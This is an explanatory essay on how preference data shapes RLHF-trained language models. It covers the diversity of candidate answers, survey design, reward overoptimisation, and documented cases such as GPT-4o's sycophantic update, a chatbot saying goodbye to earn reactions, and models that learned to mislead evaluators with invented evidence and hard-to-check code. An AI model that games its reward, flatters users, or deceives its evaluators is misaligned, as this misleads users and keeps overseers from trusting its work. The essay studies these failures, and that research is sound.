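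The evidence about candidate sets avoids these problems. In 60% to 80% of cases, four samples from a model included no answer that expressed traditional or survival values. Averaged over the models, a set of four had a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. If every sample had the same chance of being traditional, 15% per set would mean about 4% per answer, and a 95% chance of seeing one would take about 74 samples. The models can write such answers but rarely do, so the problem is coverage. Raising the sampling temperature didn't reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

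### Asking one model for four different answers

The researchers propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Ordinary sampling has no such effect, because the model writes each answer without seeing the others. The researchers asked one model to write all four answers together, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither.

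They then tested whether the candidates affect what a model can learn. They used opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, and produced candidates in three ways:

- Llama 3.3 70B answered each prompt several times independently.
- The 21 models in PRISM each answered independently, which gave the dataset's original candidates.
- Llama 3.3 70B wrote several differing answers at once.

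For each of the four values, the GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that expressed it better. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, by putting ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen answers, or training with DPO or GRPO.

When the candidates were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 models. When the candidates came from one model but differed from each other, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. The gains extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. A model can't learn about secularism from a choice between two equally secular answers, whichever value the training is meant to promote.

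No people took part in this experiment. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. It agreed with hand labels on 85.8% of comparisons for one dimension and 78.3% for the other. The trained models may have learned some of the judge's errors, which would inflate their win rates. But the judge was the same for all three sets of candidates, so its errors can't easily explain such a large gap between the sets.

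The result is evidence against a hard limit on what a model can learn from choices among its outputs. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the candidates for its own training, so it could already produce the missing answers but didn't by default. A traditional answer that is rare after the plain question is much more common after a request for diverse values, and training made it more common after the plain question too. Unlike an exploration bonus, this method left the training objective unchanged.

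The result also counts against the view that people have to write what is missing. They added only one sentence to the prompt and wrote none of the answers.

### Knowing which differences to ask for

Even with the instruction, 40% of sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. The researchers could measure those gaps only because Inglehart and Welzel had already identified the dimensions. Asking for diverse values also wouldn't help the tenant whose notice is invalid, because the answers there are missing a legal fact.

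How developers ask for candidate answers determines which preferences their data can reveal. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find how paired answers typically differ, without looking at which answer people chose. They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected using negatively correlated sampling. Both projects had told annotators to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations.

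In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Developers could discover this only because the model had offered such answers alongside others. But the model also selected sustainability as one of the themes to vary, and the data can't show which themes it left out.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, so a test can use human choices instead of a judge's. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on it and compared the model's answers to everyday dilemmas with national profiles from GLOBE, a survey of managers. Training moved the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's.

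Their own dataset takes the differences from people's replies to a large international values survey. For each respondent, a language model wrote realistic requests, each with one answer that fitted the person's views and one that didn't. Training on this data reduced the distance from the national profile by 15.7% to 27.7% in five countries. Indian evaluators had a 62% probability of finding the resulting model more typical of their country's values than the model trained on Community Alignment. In Brazil the probability was 52%, which is not a clear difference.

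Community Alignment records what individuals want from a chatbot, while the test measured national averages, so this is an imperfect comparison of candidates. It still shows one way to decide what a machine should vary, since the survey respondents supplied the differences without writing any answers.

### How alike the models are

PRISM and HelpSteer3-Preference both took candidates from many models, which should add variety if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers differ, using more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers per request from each model. It measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models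 had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than answers expressing different ideas would be, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Neither team measured how alike people's answers to the same requests would be.

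One of the requests was for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. In about 42% of random draws of four, all four would use the river. People might choose the river often too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, but an annotator who wanted a different one would often have none to pick.

Rewording the request helped only partly. When the researchers asked for startling imagery, or for something most models wouldn't write, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

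### How choices narrow the next set

People's choices may themselves contribute to the sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They represent this by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α measures how strongly raters favour text that the starting model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the best balance between reward and penalty gives

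$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises each probability to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose a secular reply has a probability of 80% and an equally good religious one 20%. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the split becomes 94% to 6%. The chance that a set of four answers includes the religious reply falls from 59% to 22%. If the trained model becomes the new reference and the raters' bias stays the same, another round lowers that chance to about 6%. This is the shrinking spread that can stall repeated selection, and people who want the religious reply get fewer chances to choose it each round.

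Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with a fitted α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may be good judgement, because typical text can be clearer.

Training on example answers, like preference training, can reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages. One line lost most of its variety during training on example answers, and the other during DPO. On a few mathematics and code tasks, DPO slightly increased variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can either increase or reduce variety.

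Training can also lose some of what good candidates contain. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each country with DPO, the models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, compared with 30% when they were trained on the preferred answers alone.

Developers can recover some variety by changing the request. Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers at once, such as five jokes, along with the probability of each. In creative writing it increased a measure of diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one joke at a time, and it recovered 66.8% of the variety the model had before preference training. Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list of all the answers worked about as well or better. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*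 also found more variety when a model wrote its answers in one list, or one after another with the earlier ones in view, than when the answers were sampled independently. These results fit the Meta study, in which the four answers also came from a single request.

### What a list of options does to an opinion poll

Survey researchers have long known that the options a survey lists affect the opinions it measures. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people which issue mattered most to their vote. Some heard five options and could name another, while the rest answered in their own words.

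| Answer | Five options read out | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue not among the five | 8% | 43% |

If the two groups were alike, about four in five of the people who would have named an unlisted issue chose a listed one, even though they could have named their own. A list can remind people of something they care about, so the open version isn't necessarily more accurate. But a developer who saw only the first column would badly underestimate how many people had other concerns.

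The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In a 2002 poll, 52% of people said President Bush should focus on domestic policy and 34% said foreign policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, 52% chose it and 33% chose domestic policy. Similarly, if a model writes a religious reply badly, religious people could appear to prefer a secular one.

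### "None of these", a text box and a reason

A "none of these" button would let the grieving user reject four secular replies, but it wouldn't record that they wanted a religious one. An annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) is even less specific. Its label "Both bad / cannot judge" covers wrong answers, malformed ones and questions that nobody could judge reliably. Cohere's form for evaluating its model *Command A* (2025) collected more detail. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could mark common faults before choosing between the answers. Two low scores show that both answers are poor, and the marks may show why, but a list of common faults will rarely include the lack of a religious perspective.

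A rejection of every answer is also of little use in training methods such as DPO, and HelpSteer3-Preference drops such cases. Developers of an image generator had the same problem with neutral votes, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) treats those votes as a reason to reconsider the criteria or consult people again. A chatbot developer could instead respond to a rejection by asking the model for four answers unlike the rejected ones. The button would then start a new search, although the user might have to press it several times.

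Even a varied set of answers can lose its value if developers discard the comparisons on which people disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three judgements of each pair that agree most, and drops the pair if those three still differ widely, partly because such disagreement may mean the task is too subjective. This makes sense when one answer is better for everyone, but for the grieving user it could remove the comparisons that show people want different things.

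A text box lets people name what is missing. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answered such questions in a political survey, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested rather than unable. A later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), found that the replies, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. But Pew Research Center notes that open questions get fewer replies than lists, because typing takes more effort than tapping an option.

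People in the 2008 poll could also name their own issue, but few did once they had heard the options. A text box beside four finished answers may have the same problem. Pew also found that people who have just answered a closed question are much more likely to repeat its ideas in an open one. Developers would therefore probably learn more by asking people what they want before showing them any answers.

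Asking annotators to explain a choice probably adds little work, as does asking them to mark passages. Annotators explained 44% of the choices in Community Alignment, and those for HelpSteer3-Preference wrote 10 to 50 words about each choice. Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of a sample of Community Alignment's explanations matched a difference their software had detected between the two answers, compared with 33.3% for differences picked at random. The explanations therefore carry information, but much of it is about the answers shown. Effortmark's *Book review* quotes the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who found no strong evidence that open questions are better in general. They still recommended asking "why" after important closed questions, and using open questions over time to catch new kinds of answer.

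Pollsters often ask a small group an open question, then offer the most common replies as options to everyone else. A developer could similarly ask a few hundred people what they would want to hear after a loss, have a model write responses that differ in those ways, and ask thousands of others to compare them. This could still miss wishes that are rare in the small group, so the developer would need to repeat the open question from time to time.

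## What repeated choosing finds when the judges are wrong

A more varied set of answers helps only if the person choosing can tell which answer is better. Suppose the landlord's letter gives the tenant 14 days to reply. One answer gives the right number but hedges, and another confidently says the tenant has 30 days. If annotators like the confident tone and don't check the letter, training makes answers like the second more common. The model can learn the false deadline this way even though nobody wrote it as an example or wanted it, because it appeared in a sample that annotators preferred.

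A wider search can make this worse, because it also turns up more answers that win without being good. Such answers can win because people choose wrongly or because the reward model copies their choices badly.

### The score rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) isolated the copying errors by replacing the human judges with a large reward model and treating its "gold" score as true quality. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised language models against these smaller reward models. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, an effect known as overoptimisation.

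The researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. With *a* and *b* as fitted coefficients, the gold score followed one curve for Best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 in the first formula, quality peaks one standard deviation above the start at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 samples. At *d* = 4, or about 24 million samples, the chosen answer is on average no better than a single random one. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results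 with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall, because it would slow progress but never reverse it. If the model's score were true quality plus unrelated noise of equal size, an answer scoring two points above average would really be about one point better.

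New comparisons of the model's latest answers can correct this. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final quality. With *b* = 0.25 and *d* = 2, ten rounds would add about 1.15. They assumed the coefficients stay the same in every round, and they didn't test the prediction.

The calculation favours repeated choosing only against copying errors, because the gold labels in this experiment were right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labelers may pick an answer that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

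### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the quality of answers varies with standard deviation σ, the average improvement over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. A developer who allows less divergence than the logarithm wastes some of the data, and one who allows much more risks overoptimisation.

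The logarithm grows slowly. In the most favourable case, *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by about a quarter, from about 4.2σ to 5.2σ.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model, the best quality reached followed this pattern closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern also held, a little more loosely, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But the proof assumes that developers pick the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that choose each new pair based on earlier answers, as in the backflip experiment. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

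According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and can begin before training has gone through the data once. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result for methods like DPO, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with a billion.

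Meta saw this effect in a model for social chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model, most of which increased users' engagement. For version 12, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of cases on user conversations, compared with a win rate of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On the company's internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. When Meta tested the version on users, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot is good for people, so this case shows only that the reward model stopped predicting the engagement Meta wanted.

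### When judges share a preference for agreement

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that many judges share does not. One such bias favours answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common, using the exponential formula for the best balance between reward and penalty. Let *s* be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse a user's mistake. Let *w*₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among those answers and *w*₀ the average among answers that correct the mistake. Training then changes the share by

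$$\frac{s(1-s)(w_1 - w_0)}{s\,w_1 + (1-s)\,w_0}$$

Sycophancy increases whenever *w*₁ is larger than *w*₀. Suppose the tenant wrongly writes that the letter allows 30 days, and every answer that agrees scores one point higher than every answer that corrects the error.

| Answers that agree before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

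A mild bias can thus turn an occasional fault into the usual answer, although a fault that was extremely rare stays rare.

To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

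Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, the bias is a particular risk in ratings from ordinary users, who judge answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

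The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. A shorter statement published days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

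Users' choices also helped the update pass its final review. In a trial before release, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' choices and later called this the wrong decision.

Other research suggests that such ratings can mislead in the same direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an assistant might be undermining users' own judgement. Conversations with moderate or severe signs got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The researchers warn about the incentives that training on such ratings would create.

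### "Bye!" and goblins

Selection can also amplify a habit that merely accompanied what people liked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to attract "love" reactions. Users often gave a heart when they closed a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The trained model said goodbye more often, in some conversations on every turn, although no user had asked it to leave.

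OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" to a reward for style. ChatGPT used the word 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the personality, but they contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

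The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks later training helped it spread, because developers reused some of the model's own answers as examples, so the next model mentioned goblins more often from the start. The company doesn't say that human ratings produced this reward, but the case still shows how repeated selection can build up a trait that was at first too rare to notice.

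### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Errors that the judge can't see are harder to correct than goblins, which a person can spot and object to once they appear too often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes such unseen errors more common.

One task used questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators judged 250 problems per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

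The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a general reward model built from votes on a public chatbot site and once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

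| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

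The study has a serious weakness. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the study's code cut the passages so short that about 87% of questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason first, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

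Wen's team stood by their claim in a reply included in another version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real judges don't have time to check long documents, and that many companies also have to shorten texts. But a developer would rarely choose to train a model on questions it can't answer, so the numbers in the table probably overstate the effect in ordinary training. Both sets of results fit the narrower conclusion that training finds persuasive answers when the judge can't check them and correct ones when it can.

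*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern, which has not been disputed in the same way. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a test about selling products, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Is staying close to the starting model a safeguard?

People who favour a strong KL penalty can cite these cases in its defence. Keeping the model close to the reference model makes it harder for training to find answers that exploit the judges. In the bottom row of the sycophancy table, for example, a false answer that began at one in 10,000 was still below 1% after training. On this view, limiting discovery is worthwhile because nobody knows in advance whether a discovery will be good.

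But the penalty depends only on how an answer's probability changes, not on whether the answer is true. If a false answer had started with the same probability and earned the same reward as the accurate one that put the tenant's deadline first, it would have become just as common. The penalty also does little about faults that are already common, such as agreeing with a tenth of the users who make a mistake. And if developers use each trained model as the next reference, as some do, the penalty then measures change from a model that already has the faults it picked up in training.

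Gao and colleagues tested the penalty and found that models at the same distance from the starting model had the same true quality with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early does prevent harm, but developers have to know when to stop, and they can't tell from the reward model's score, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. They need an independent check, such as Meta's trials on users or new human judgements from people with more time.

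### Would an editor have caught the error?

Another proposed remedy is to have people write and edit answers. A correction records what the person wanted, while a ranking records only which answer looked better. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that asking "which response is better?" discards the reasons for a choice, so agreement can be mistaken for quality however many comparisons developers collect. The GPT-4o episode gives this some support, because a few testers' remarks pointed towards a problem that the users' ratings had missed.

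An evaluator who believes a wrong answer has no reason to change it. Wen's evaluators accepted about 70% of the wrong answers from the model trained on general preferences, and they would have left those errors in place if they had edited the answers with the same beliefs. Their written comments were no more reliable. After reading an argument that rested on invented statistics, one evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

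Writing an answer from scratch may offer more protection than editing one. A person who has to state the tenant's deadline must look for it in the letter, without first seeing a confident wrong answer. Also, if 5% of human-written answers contain a mistake, a model that imitates them perfectly will make mistakes about 5% of the time. By contrast, training against a reward model with a blind spot favours answers that exploit it, which can raise a 1% fault to 36%, as in the table. Developers lose this advantage if they use the human-written text to train a reward model and then optimise against that reward model.

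None of the experiments described here compares ranking with editing using the same flawed judges. Wen and colleagues asked people only whether an output was correct, and they list more detailed feedback as an open question. The studies of edits and marked passages measured whether people or simulated users liked the results, not whether hidden errors remained. A direct test would give two groups of similar people the same answers and the same few minutes, and have one group rank the answers while the other edits them. Researchers would then train one model on the rankings and another on the edits, and experts with unlimited time would count the errors in each model's outputs.
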